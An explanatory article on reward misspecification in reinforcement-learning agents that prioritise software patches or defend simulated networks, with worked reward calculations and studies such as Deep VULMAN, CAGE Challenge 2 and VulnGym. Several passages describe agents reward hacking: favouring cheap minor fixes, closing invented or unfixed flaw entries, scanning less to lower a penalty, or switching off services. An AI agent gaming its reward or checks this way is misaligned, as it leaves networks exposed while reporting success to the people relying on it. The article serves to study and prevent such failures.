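# Reward misspecification in security agents trained on a weighted sum of asset value, cost and critical-vulnerability penalties

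## What the agent is asked to maximise, and how that can differ from what is wanted

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a number, the reward, that it receives after each action. Researchers have used it to train programs that decide which software flaws an organisation should repair, or how to drive an intruder out of a network. Most of this training takes place in simulators, because the program has to make mistakes to learn, and those mistakes could do harm on a working network.

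The designer of a security agent has to write its reward as a formula before training starts. A common formula multiplies each of several measurable quantities by a fixed weight and adds the results. Reward misspecification means that the formula ranks some behaviours differently from how the organisation would. An agent trained on a misspecified reward can score highly and still leave the network badly defended.

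### How an agent learns from reward

The learning program is the agent, and everything outside it (machines, users, attacker) is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and then gets a reward. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, gives a typical set of rewards for network defence: −2 when an attacker compromises a machine, −1 for restoring one, and +0.1 for making no intervention.

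An untrained policy is more or less arbitrary. The agent tries actions, partly at random, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. This takes a great many tries. *Deep VULMAN* (Hore, Shah and Bastian, 2022), a system for managing software flaws, allowed up to 200 million training steps of one simulated week each, or nearly four million simulated years. It added random noise to the agent's choices, reduced the noise as training went on, and removed it for the final test. The organisation's intentions affect training only through what the designer has built, which includes the simulator, the set of available actions and, above all, the reward.

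What training tries to maximise is a long-run total, and the next reward is only one part of it. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor, γ, is part of how an organisation states what it wants, even if nobody thought of it that way, because it sets how much later rewards and penalties count. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, works through a case with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward. For an agent that acts once a week, a breach a year away counts at about 59% of its full penalty when γ is 0.99, and at less than half a percent when γ is 0.9.

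Agents usually train in episodes, which are stretches of steps after which the simulator resets, though real networks do not reset. Hicks and colleagues warn that a fixed episode prevents agents from learning about consequences that come after it ends and biases them towards short-term wins, while some real attackers gain access months or years before they strike.

### Two security jobs

Choosing which flaws to fix is mostly a problem of scarce staff time, because there are always more flaws than the security team has hours to fix. Scanning software lists the known flaws on the organisation's machines, each with a severity score, and the team responds by patching, upgrading, disabling a service or adding a filter. In Deep VULMAN, each step is a week and an episode might last a month. The simulator generates new flaws at average rates from 40 to 600 a week, drawing on records of 98,842 instances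 collected over two years at a real security operations centre. The agent decides how much staff time to spend each week, and a separate optimisation program then picks the flaws to fix. Hours saved in a quiet week carry over to a busy one, so the task needs a learning agent that plans ahead.

The usual test bed for agents that respond to intruders is CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition in which an agent defends a small simulated company network against scripted attackers. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes the network as 13 machines in three zones. The attacker starts among the ordinary user machines, works through the enterprise zone and tries to disrupt a server in the operational zone. The defender sees only part of what is happening. According to *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it can analyse the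 processes on a machine, terminate malicious ones, restore the machine to an earlier clean state, monitor traffic or set up decoy services.

### The weighted sum, with a small example

For the flaw-fixing job, a reward of the kind at issue looks like this:

r = wA·A − wC·C − wK·K

A is the total value of the machines on which the agent fixed flaws during the step, measured in the points the organisation uses to rate its assets. C is the number of staff hours spent. K is the number of critical flaws (those in the highest severity class) still open when the step ends. The designer sets the three weights w, all zero or positive, before training.

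The formula is a simplified composite. Deep VULMAN's reward has two weighted terms, one for the importance of the flaws fixed and one for the resources used, and no term for flaws left open. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) gives the reward for CAGE Challenge 2, which is also a weighted sum but contains only penalties.

The weights set the trade-offs between the three terms. If wA is 1 and wC is 0.5, an hour of work offsets half a point of asset value. If wK is 2, leaving one critical flaw open for a week lowers the reward as much as four hours of work. Doubling all three weights does not change how outcomes rank, so only their ratios express a preference, although their size can still affect how training runs.

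For example, an agent with six hours available in one week can fix a critical flaw on a database server, fix six minor flaws on test machines, or do nothing.

| Choice for the week | A | C | K | Reward (wA = 1, wC = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the critical flaw (server value 10) | 10 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Fix six minor flaws (machine value 2 each) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 9 − wK |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | −wK |

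Suppose the organisation wants the database server fixed, as most would. With wK = 1, fixing the minor flaws earns 8 and fixing the critical flaw on the database server earns 7, so an agent that maximises reward leaves the critical flaw open. The two choices score the same at wK = 2, so wK must exceed 2 for the agent to prefer fixing the critical flaw. Changing the cost weight, wC, doesn't affect which repair scores higher, because both take six hours. Raising wC would therefore change nothing until the hourly cost exceeded 2, when the agent would stop fixing anything.

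This illustration covers a single week. Over a four-week month, with new minor flaws every week and no discounting, an agent that fixes the database server first loses 2 points once but avoids the penalty four times, so any wK above 0.5 would be enough to make that the better choice. Hore and colleagues criticise earlier methods of selecting flaws for the same pattern, saying that they maximise a cumulative score within a fixed time budget and so prefer a larger number of less important flaws if those are quick to fix.

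### A wrong reward or a bad learner

Misspecification is a property of the formula. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey mainly about language models, define it as a failure of the written reward to preserve the order of preference that the true objective implies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put a closely related idea in mathematical form. Let J₁(π) be the total that a policy π can expect under the true objective, and J₂(π) the total under the written reward. The pair is "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ with

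J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

in other words, if the written reward prefers the worse of the two. With wK = 1, patching test machines and patching the database server are such a pair.

Their example, a cleaning robot, is similar to the patching problem. Cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen has true values of 1, 1.5 and 3, but the designer simplifies by giving a reward of 1 for each room. The robot then gets more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, though the kitchen is worth more than the two combined. If the kitchen were worth 2, the same simplification would do no harm, because the attic and bedroom together would be worth more than the kitchen. Whether the simplification is safe depends on how the combined value of the smaller items compares with the value of the larger one.

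Skalse and colleagues also prove that if the agent may choose among all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, a written reward that differs from the true one is always hackable, unless the two order every policy identically or one of them is constant. A written reward can avoid this when the set of policies is limited. In the weekly example, any wK above 2 puts all three choices in the right order. A single misranked pair is enough to make a reward hackable, however unlikely training is to come across that pair. By this standard nearly every practical reward is misspecified, so the designer still has to judge how bad the misranked policies are and whether training will reach them.

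Reward hacking occurs when training produces behaviour that raises the reward while failing or harming the intended objective. It requires no intent to cheat, and the agent that patches test machines is correctly maximising the reward it was given. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different threshold, counting a policy as reward hacking when it does worse on the true objective than a reference policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. This lets a security team measure an agent against its own current practice, but the verdict depends on the reference. The agent in the example is reward hacking when compared with a team that always fixes critical flaws first, but it is an improvement on a team that fixes nothing.

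Neither term fits an agent that has simply learned badly. A fairly simple way to tell the difference is to calculate what the wanted behaviour would have scored under the same reward. With wK = 1, the agent earns 8 for patching the test machines, while the wanted behaviour would have earned 7, so the reward is at fault and further training will only entrench the result. If wK = 3 and the agent still patches the test machines, it earns 6, while the wanted behaviour would have earned 7. In that case the reward ranks the choices correctly and the problem is in the training, perhaps too few steps or too little exploration. The check requires someone to specify the wanted behaviour well enough to score it, which is easy for one week of patching and much harder for a long defence against an intruder.

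Some failures under a correct reward look much like reward hacking. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner, which always earned reward during training. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that one too and accumulated negative reward. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is ordinary incompetence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also distinguishes a flawed specification from an unintended goal that happens to fit the training data. A security agent could develop such a goal if every critical flaw in its training data were on a database server. It might learn to patch database servers, and keep doing so when the critical flaw was on a mail gateway.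 Rewriting the reward would not fix this, but more varied training data might.

### Wrong weights, wrong measure, too narrow a scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts the faulty rewards in its experiments into three kinds, which also apply well to security. A reward has the wrong weights when it includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. It has the wrong measure (which the paper calls "ontological" misspecification) when it uses the wrong quantity to represent a concept, as when a traffic planner who cares about commuting time rewards average speed. Its scope is too narrow when it measures the right thing in only some of the relevant places or times, such as congestion on highways but not on the side streets that take the overflow.

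The reward weights in CAGE Challenge 2 are questionable. The defender loses 1 point for restoring a machine and 0.1 points for each step that an intruder controls a user machine, so one restore carries the same penalty as ten steps of intrusion. Bates and colleagues suspect that the restore penalty steers agents away from cleaning up user machines, although the attacker has to pass through those to reach anything important. Their results are consistent with this. In simulated episodes of 100 steps, agents trained on the competition's reward restored enterprise machines about 57 times on average and user machines about 16 times. Agents trained on a much simpler reward, which gave 1 point for each step with no compromised machine and the attacker still in the user zone, restored enterprise machines about 3 times and user machines about 63 times. The two rewards differ in more than the restore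 penalty, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. The competition's reward also did better on one important measure, and an organisation that cares about little else might consider its weights right: the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.03 times per episode, against 0.28 under the simpler reward.

In the original simulator for the same competition, the penalty was supposed to reflect how many machines the attacker had exploited. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that only certain types of exploit reliably triggered it, so the reward could miss other break-ins. They thought it likely that the simulator's bugs had influenced the strategies agents learned, though they did not measure by how much, and they released a corrected version. A more common measurement error, which involves no bug, is using a severity score to stand in for the risk to a particular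 organisation.

The clearest example of limited scope is the timing of the reward. Many simulators compute it once, at the end of each step, after both sides have moved. If the attacker takes a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward does not count the break-in. Bates and colleagues tested this in Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator, with an attacker that moved first, attacked in nine steps out of ten and never failed. Agents that received a point for every step ending with a clean network scored 100 out of 100, even though the attacker took an average of 0.9 machines per step. No policy could have done better in that setting, so the omission did not harm training there. But this reward gives the same score to a defence that prevents break-ins and one that restores machines afterwards, and on a real network an intruder may need only a moment to copy a file.

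The same failure can have more than one diagnosis. In the weekly example, wK = 1 looks too low, and raising it above 2 gets the critical flaw fixed. The fault could equally be in the measure A, which adds up machine values so that six test machines outrank a database server, a ranking nobody in the organisation believes. If the designer changes only the weight, the failure can return. Suppose the designer settles on wK = 3 and the staff then get quicker, so that eight minor flaws fit into the same six hours. Fixing those now earns 13 − 3 = 10, against 7 for the database server, and the critical flaw stays open again until somebody raises wK above 6.

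## Choosing the terms: what asset value, cost and severity scores leave out

In the weekly example, the value of the database server, the six staff hours and the single critical flaw were given. On a real network, these numbers come from an inventory, a time estimate and a public database of flaws. The organisation wants less harm from attackers and less disruption from its own defences, but it can't measure either directly while an agent trains. The reward therefore has to use proxy terms, which are measurable quantities that stand in for these goals.

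### Severity scores and the penalty for critical flaws

The penalty term K counts critical flaws, and security teams commonly define "critical" using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much that could harm a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. In current versions, a score of 9.0 or higher is critical. The published score is the same for a server that faces the internet and for one in a locked laboratory, and it doesn't depend on whether any attacker has used the flaw.

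Attackers exploit few known flaws. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the public register of known flaws, where each entry is called a CVE, gained more than 100,000 entries in 2026 by mid-November. That is about twice the total for 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays an estimate from the security company VulnCheck that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, 85 of them critical, and attackers had exploited one of the 1,415 by then, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). At least 84 of the critical flaws would therefore have added to K with no known attack behind them. Some may still turn out to matter, so a security team can't ignore them, but K is a poor measure of how much danger the organisation is in.

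The preference for quick repairs also arises among critical flaws, because each adds the same amount to K. For example, one critical flaw might be under active attack and take six hours to fix, while six others that nobody is attacking take an hour each. Fixing the six quick flaws would lower K by 6, while fixing the dangerous one in the same time would lower it by 1.

The cut-off at 9.0 causes a separate problem, for example in the weekly choice between the database server (value 10) and the six test machines (total value 12) when wK = 3.

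| CVSS score of the database server's flaw | Reward for fixing it | Reward for fixing the test machines | What the agent fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 12 − 3 − 3 = 6 | Database server |
| 8.9 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 12 − 3 = 9 | Test machines |

The database server would get its patch if its flaw scored 9.0 instead of 8.9. At 8.9 the flaw doesn't count as critical, so K is zero whichever job the agent chooses, and raising wK doesn't help. A penalty that rises gradually with the score would remove this jump, but it would still measure severity, not risk.

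Real attackers use flaws below the cut-off. *VulnGym* (Della Penna, Parracino et al., 2026) cites evidence that ransomware groups have repeatedly used flaws with medium or low scores. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, draws on decoy machines that record what attackers try. It labels seven flaws for the first week of September 2026. One, in a Citrix product, scores 6.1, but the other six score 9.3 or higher, so severity still has some value as a guide. The decoy data also show only what attackers were looking for, not where they succeeded.

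A designer can easily find the effect of a cut-off by plotting the share of flaws that the agent fixes within a month against their CVSS scores. A sharp rise between 8.9 and 9.0, with a growing backlog of old flaws just below 9.0, means that the agent has learned the cut-off.

### Missing scores and invented flaws

The supply of severity scores has also changed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to aim to analyse every CVE for its National Vulnerability Database and add its own severity score. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would analyse only priority flaws, and would no longer routinely score flaws that the submitting organisation had already scored. According to ITPro, the priorities are flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that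 an executive order defines as critical.

*Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) reports that NIST gave CVSS scores to 2,645 of the 13,441 CVEs published between 15 April and 15 June, or about one in five. The post advertises a service that fills such gaps, so Bos has some reason to stress them, and many of the other flaws probably carry a score from the organisation that registered them. But those organisations differ in expertise and consistency, and some have a stake in the score. If a software maker gives a flaw in its own product 8.8 where NIST would have given 9.1, the flaw drops out of K.

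Some flaws may have no score when the agent has to act, so the designer needs to decide how to treat a blank. If the program that computes K treats a blank as zero, the agent can leave the flaw open without penalty. If it treats a blank as a 10, the agent will use staff time on flaws nobody has assessed. Neither choice is obviously right, but leaving it to the software's default is the worst option. An agent trained on records from before April 2026 may also have learned from a mix of scores that no longer exists.

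Some flaws in the database do not even exist. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the software company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 CVEs from a single source. They reached the US government's database, and one had a score of 10. An invented critical flaw raises K as a real one does, and an agent that closes the entry removes the whole penalty for it, perhaps with a few minutes' work. The agent can also remove the penalty for a real flaw without fixing it, if it can mark the flaw as a false alarm or an accepted risk. Either practice would be detectable, because the number of closed entries would grow faster than the number of machines whose software or settings had changed.

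### Predicted and confirmed exploitation

Two other public sources reflect attackers' behaviour more closely. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists flaws for which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has evidence of real attacks. CISA started the catalogue in 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

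A probability is useful because a designer can multiply it by a loss. Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025), in *CyGATE*, a simulated contest between an attacker and a defender who patches, calculate the risk from a flaw as

risk = business value × impact × likelihood,

where the impact is the fraction of the machine's value that an attack would destroy. Take a flaw on a database server with value 10, impact 0.9 and likelihood 0.01. Its risk is 0.09. A flaw on a test machine with value 2, impact 0.5 and likelihood 0.3 has a risk of 0.3, so it comes first, although both the machine and the flaw look less important. Likelihoods can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so they can easily swamp the other two numbers. That makes errors in them expensive. Jiang and colleagues estimate likelihood with a model that itself learned from EPSS scores and KEV listings, so it can inherit the mistakes of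 both.

EPSS estimates whether attackers will use a flaw somewhere in the world, not whether they will use it against a particular organisation. The estimate also changes over time, so a penalty proportional to it can fall in a week when the agent did nothing. An agent may find that waiting for the estimate to drop earns more reward than patching. The sign of this would be a penalty that falls in weeks without patches.

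KEV lists a flaw only after a confirmed attack. A penalty that covers only listed flaws therefore produces few false alarms, but it gives the agent no reason to patch earlier unless the simulator lets it learn which flaws are likely to be listed. An agent that waits for the listing loses most of the time it had to patch. Cornelißen cites VulnCheck's count, in which the median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attacks that follow the release of working exploit code come much faster, often within 48 hours.

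US policy has moved away from severity scores in the same period. A June 2026 directive to federal agencies, CISA's *BOD 26-04*, ranks flaws by four things:

- whether outsiders can reach the affected system
- whether the flaw is in KEV
- whether an attacker could automate the whole exploit
- whether success gives partial or total control

Agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. The approach is attractive to a reward designer because CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE, though the organisation has to answer the first from its own records.

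However, the directive can't serve as a reward as it stands. In the worst cases it allows three days for a fix, and an agent that acts once a week, as in Deep VULMAN, could miss that deadline without the delay affecting its reward. The directive also requires agencies to check whether an attacker has already used the most serious flaws, because a patch rarely removes an existing intruder. K, by contrast, falls as soon as the flaw is closed, even if an attacker got in beforehand.

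### A trained attacker against fixed patching rules

VulnGym, a simulator from July 2026, tests how well some of these proxies protect a network. The attacker is a reinforcement-learning agent, but the defender doesn't learn and uses a fixed rule to decide the order in which it patches flaws. The results are therefore evidence about the quality of the proxies, but not direct evidence of how a trained defender would exploit them.

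Della Penna and colleagues simulated networks of 100 machines with real flaws from 2020, arranged either in layers or as a branching tree. Each episode covers a year. The attacker can scan machines, exploit flaws, steal credentials and move between machines. Its reward for a successful action is the action's importance multiplied by the machine's importance. The researchers modelled two real hacking groups. The simulated APT41 tries to steal or destroy data, and the simulated APT28 tries to knock machines out of service. Either wins if it succeeds on at least three database machines.

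The defender scans once a week and then works through the flaws it finds, using one of three rules to set the order. One rule puts flaws with the highest CVSS scores first, another favours flaws on the most important machines, and the third favours flaws on the machines most central to the network's layout. The researchers tried each rule at three levels of staffing and ran every combination 100 times. With no defender, the attackers always won. The table gives the percentage of simulated years in which the attacker won in the layered network.

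| Patching rule | APT41, regular staffing | APT41, high staffing | APT28, regular staffing | APT28, high staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity first | 100 | 83 | 99 | 94 |
| Centrality first | 100 | 92 | 100 | 99 |
| Importance first | 30 | 3 | 94 | 81 |

Against the data thieves, patching important machines first made a very large difference, while using severity scores made none until staffing was high. Results on the tree network were similar. Every rule did badly against APT28, probably because that attacker needs only one successful action on each database machine, so patching has fewer chances to stop it.

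The simulation also recorded several other measures that a designer might put in a reward, but some of them rank the rules wrongly. With high staffing in the layered network, APT41 got into 19% of machines when the defender put importance first and 15% when it put severity first. A reward that penalised each compromised machine equally would score the severity rule higher, even though the attacker won 83% of the time under that rule and 3% under the importance rule. (In the tree network the two rules were almost level, at 12% and 13%.) Speed is also a poor guide. With regular staffing against APT41 in the layered network, the severity rule closed flaws in 7 days on average and left 11 waiting, while the importance rule took 10 days and left 14.

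It is less clear how well the importance rule would work on a real network. The attacker earns more reward for attacking more important machines, and the defender also ranks flaws by importance, so the setup in effect gives the defender the attacker's priorities. Della Penna and colleagues acknowledge that they reward the attacker for going after critical assets, and argue that this is realistic for groups that pick their targets. That seems reasonable for a determined data thief, but less so for criminals who take whatever they can reach. The attacker also trained without a defender, and might have found other routes if it had trained against importance-first patching. Finally, patching a machine in VulnGym removes the attacker unless it has already secured its access, which favours the defender more than CISA's warning suggests is realistic.

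### Asset value

If importance matters this much, the reward needs good asset values, and these are largely a matter of judgement. A person or a commercial product rates each machine by its role and the sensitivity of its data. Jiang and colleagues mention one such product, from Tenable, which rates machines from 0 to 10. Their own score combines a machine's business value with its position in the network, recent attacks on it and outside threat intelligence.

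The ratings only cover machines that someone has listed. A forgotten server has no value in the reward and adds no flaws to K, so the agent gets no reward for patching it and no penalty when an attacker takes it. A machine the organisation scrapped last year may still be listed at its old value, and an agent could collect reward for supposedly fixing it. Matching flaws to machines leaves further gaps, because it relies on standard product names. By Bos's count, NIST had supplied such names for 6,755 of the 8,342 flaws it had marked as priorities. A flaw with no product name attached may never be listed against the machine that has it. If K counts only the flaws that scans have found, an agent that controls the scanning can lower K by scanning less.

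A machine's value also depends on what it gives access to. Suppose an administrator's laptop has a rating of 1 but stores the password to the database server, which has a rating of 10. If an intruder on the laptop has an even chance of getting into the server, the expected loss from a break-in on the laptop is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. An agent using the original ratings would treat the laptop as one of the least important machines on the network. If the administrator deletes the password, the right figure drops back to 1. The designer therefore has to recalculate the values as the network changes or accept that they will become inaccurate.

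VulnGym's centrality rule, which uses a machine's connections as a shortcut for finding gateways, did no better than the severity rule against APT41 and slightly worse with high staffing. A machine can have many connections but lead to nothing an attacker wants. Its importance seems to depend on whether it lies on a path to something valuable. In the layered network, the simulated attacker kept passing through machine 68, which got little attention under the severity rule. Logging which machines attackers pass through in simulation, and comparing them with the value table, would expose ratings that are too low.

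Even with perfect ratings, the agent can inflate A, because the example formula credits a machine's whole value every time the agent fixes something on it. Suppose the database server has three minor flaws that take two hours each to fix. Fixing all three in one week scores 10 − 3 = 7. Fixing one a week for three weeks scores 10 − 1 = 9 each time, or 27 in total, for the same six hours. The second plan scores nearly four times as much, even though it leaves two of the flaws open for longer. An agent that learns this will keep returning to the same few valuable machines, making one small repair each week. Rewarding the agent for how much it reduces the risk on a machine would remove this incentive, provided that the designer has a usable estimate of risk.

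### Cost

Staff time is the usual measure of cost because organisations already record it. *VPnet* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a system that learns to choose which flaws to fix, defines cost as the estimated time to patch. VulnGym uses a similar measure. It starts from one day, doubles the time for operating-system flaws, and multiplies the result by 0.3 times the number of affected machines, so an operating-system flaw on 20 machines takes 1 × 2 × 0.3 × 20 = 12 days at regular staffing. Della Penna and colleagues note that patches can also disrupt a business through human error or by breaking software that relies on the updated component, but their formula has no term for either.

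An agent whose reward measures cost in staff hours will prefer actions whose costs fall on somebody else. A security team can deal with a flaw by patching the software or disabling the service that contains it. In the weekly example, patching the database server earns 7, while switching off the database might take only half an hour and earn 10 − 0.25 = 9.75. Both close the flaw, so the agent would learn to switch off the database. This case would be easy to notice, but smaller ones are harder to spot, such as restarting servers during the working day because it takes the same staff hours as at night. Signs of the problem would appear in records that the reward leaves out, including help desk calls, reversed patches and hours of lost service.

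Adding a downtime term to the reward helps only if the simulator produces downtime. If simulated patches never fail and simulated services have no users, the term is always zero and its weight makes no difference. To simulate this, the designer would need to know how often each kind of patch breaks something, and an organisation may have few records of that. Some failures also appear long after the patch, such as when a monthly payroll program stops working. Whoever reads the logs then has to connect the failure to a change made weeks earlier, and a training episode may end before the failure appears.

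Partly for this reason, some practitioners would keep agents away from important machines for now. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Poireault that AI repairs may suit test environments and laboratories but not yet production systems (*NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026).

Even the estimated staff hours may be wrong. If every job takes twice the estimate, the effect is much like changing the cost weight. An error that affects only one kind of job is worse, because it changes which flaws seem quickest to fix. If the estimate for operating-system patches is double the true figure, the agent will avoid them, and the backlog will fill with operating-system flaws. Comparing estimated hours with logged hours for each kind of repair is a simple way to catch this.

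### When the agent's own tools corrupt the reward

A well-chosen reward term can still be computed wrongly. *The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes this in experiments with an agent that tests web applications for weaknesses, run on laboratory targets. Part of the agent's reward was for trying something new, which the software judged by looking for repeated combinations of tool and web address. Some tools did not take a web address, so the log left that field blank, the check for repeats failed, and every rerun counted as new. In two of the experiment's conditions, the agents got stuck running one tool over and over although it failed every time. Only one of the two agents' tools recorded an address, so that agent scored −8.1 while the other scored +44.4.

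Other faults came from safety features and supporting software. The scanner's limiter, which stopped it from overloading targets, returned the same error code as a broken target, so an agent learning from reward learned to avoid the targets that the limiter was protecting. A language model that annotated the findings wrote verdicts that contradicted the evidence. A missing software component produced about 777 error records for a tool that never reached any target.

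The agents had already learned from the bad numbers, so correcting the log afterwards was not enough and Moutesidis had to run the comparison again. In a later campaign without the tool failures, the two versions that learned from reward gathered no more evidence than a version that ignored reward. This is one researcher's account of one scanner, so it can't show how common such faults are. But a patching agent depends on similar tools. If its flaw scanner crashes and returns an empty list, K falls to zero and the agent's score rises, even if no flaw has been fixed.

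### A check for each proposed term

A designer can put each term through four steps before training starts, mostly on paper.

1. Find out which record the number comes from, who or what writes it, and how old it can be. Then work out what the agent would receive if that record were blank or the tool behind it crashed.
2. Look for the cheapest action that improves the number. If it would not make an attacker's job harder, or if it only moves a cost to another department, the agent has a shortcut.
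3. Move the input slightly across any cut-off and see whether the agent's best choice changes. If it does, ask whether anyone on the security team would defend the change.
4. Rank a few simple patching rules by the term alone, then by how often a simulated attacker reaches its goal against each. In VulnGym's layered network, a count of compromised machines fails this step.

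## Adding up many vulnerabilities: totals, averages and ratios

A severity score or a risk estimate describes one flaw, but a scan of a large network can list tens of thousands. The reward has to combine these scores into one number, usually by adding them, averaging them or dividing their sum by the cost of the work. The choice of method can change what an agent does on the same network.

Suppose a team has twelve hours and seven flaws to fix. One flaw is important, with a score of 0.9 out of 1, and takes six hours. The other six score 0.3 and take an hour each.

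| Work done | Hours | Total score | Average score | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important flaw only | 6 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.150 |
| Six minor flaws | 6 | 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| All seven | 12 | 2.7 | 0.39 | 0.225 |

If the reward is the total, the agent fixes everything. If it is the average, the agent fixes only the important flaw and leaves six hours unused. If it is the total per hour, the agent fixes only the minor flaws. With just six hours available, an agent rewarded on the total would also choose the minor flaws.

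### Totals and counts

Several tools for choosing which flaws to fix optimise a total. *VULCON*, which Farris, Shah and colleagues published in 2018, uses scan reports, asset ratings and staff numbers to reduce both the time flaws stay open and a "total vulnerability exposure" score. On several months of real scan data, it cut total exposure by 8.97%. *Towards Optimal Triage and Mitigation of Context-Sensitive Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2022) introduced VPSS, which uses machine learning to give each flaw a priority score, selects flaws that fit the available staff time, and assigns them to people with the right skills. *RiskBridge* (2026) also seeks the largest cumulative reduction in risk. These are optimisation methods, not reinforcement-learning agents, but an agent rewarded on the same total would have an incentive to make the same choices.

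Hore and colleagues criticise methods including VULCON and VPSS for letting quick, minor repairs crowd out important ones. Hore and Shah had both worked on VPSS, so they were partly criticising their own method. The six-hour case above fits their objection. But a total that favours small repairs isn't always wrong. If the scores measured expected losses, six losses of 0.3 would be worse than one of 0.9, and the team should fix the minor flaws first.

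Severity scores don't measure losses. Shaffer and Voicu point out in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) that CVSS assigns numbers to ordered categories and then does arithmetic on them. A flaw that scores 9 is more severe than one that scores 3, but the scale gives no basis for treating it as equal to three of them.

A count is a total in which every flaw scores 1. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, trained a patching agent whose cost rises with the number of open flaws, the patching effort and any change in that effort. They tested it on a record of more than 4,400 flaws in open-source projects. With up to one patch per six-minute step, the agent cut the average number of open flaws from 219.9 to 13.0. In a separate test that held total patching effort to the estimated historical level, the average fell from 267.5 to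 146.6. The record contains no attacks, so these results don't show whether the agent would reduce break-ins.

In the model used by Yun and colleagues, a flaw leaves the count when staff patch it or when an attacker exploits it, so a break-in lowers the count without the effort of patching. This can make the count misleading. In a calculation with fixed patching rates, cutting an already low rate to 10% of the rate at which flaws arrived raised the average backlog only from 52.1% to 57.4% of a reference level, while break-ins rose from about 70 to 84 per unit of time. The count did no obvious harm to the trained agent, which reduced break-ins by up to 55% in simulations that included attacks. Still, it would be safer to keep an exploited flaw in the count until someone patches it, a change that Yun and colleagues describe as straightforward.

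### Deep VULMAN's average

Deep VULMAN replaces the total with an average. Each flaw gets a score from five equally weighted attributes: the machine's value, its relevance to the organisation, how poorly protected it is, the flaw's CVSS severity, and whether the machine appears in an intrusion alert. The first three range from 0.1 for low priority to 1 for high, severity is rescaled to at most 1, and the alert counts as 1 or 0. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0 on a high-value, highly relevant and poorly protected database server with no alert scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0) / 5 = 0.78.

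The optimiser picks the flaws with the highest average score that fit into the staff time the agent has allotted for the week. The two reward terms have equal weights that add up to 1, and each unit of staff time costs 0.00001. With time in minutes, the reward is

r = 0.5 × (average score of the flaws fixed) − 0.5 × 0.00001 × (minutes used).

Hore and colleagues tested the trained system on a year of real records from the operations centre whose data they had used to build the simulator. Compared with VPSS and VULCON, it selected more flaws from high-value machines, web and database servers, poorly protected machines and machines with intrusion alerts. In one month they describe, the agent allotted less than an even share of staff time to the first two weeks and saved the rest for later, when more flaws arrived.

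The test shows that Deep VULMAN chose the kinds of flaws its designers wanted, but not that it would have prevented break-ins. The test also somewhat favoured Deep VULMAN, because all four categories in the comparison are among the five attributes in the system's score.

The printed formulas don't seem to explain these results. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, applies the reward above to invented flaws. Suppose one flaw scores 0.9 and nineteen others score 0.75, and each takes 60 minutes to fix. All twenty count as critical, because the paper sets the critical threshold for its own score at 0.75.

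- Fixing only the top flaw earns 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.00001 × 60 = 0.4497.
- Fixing all twenty lowers the average to 0.7575 and earns 0.5 × 0.7575 − 0.5 × 0.00001 × 1,200 = 0.37275.

The agent loses about 17% of its reward by fixing nineteen more critical flaws. Almost all of the loss comes from the lower average rather than the extra staff time. If the reward uses total score, a repair raises it whenever the repair's score is worth more than its cost, but if the reward uses the average, the repair raises it only if its score is also above the current average.

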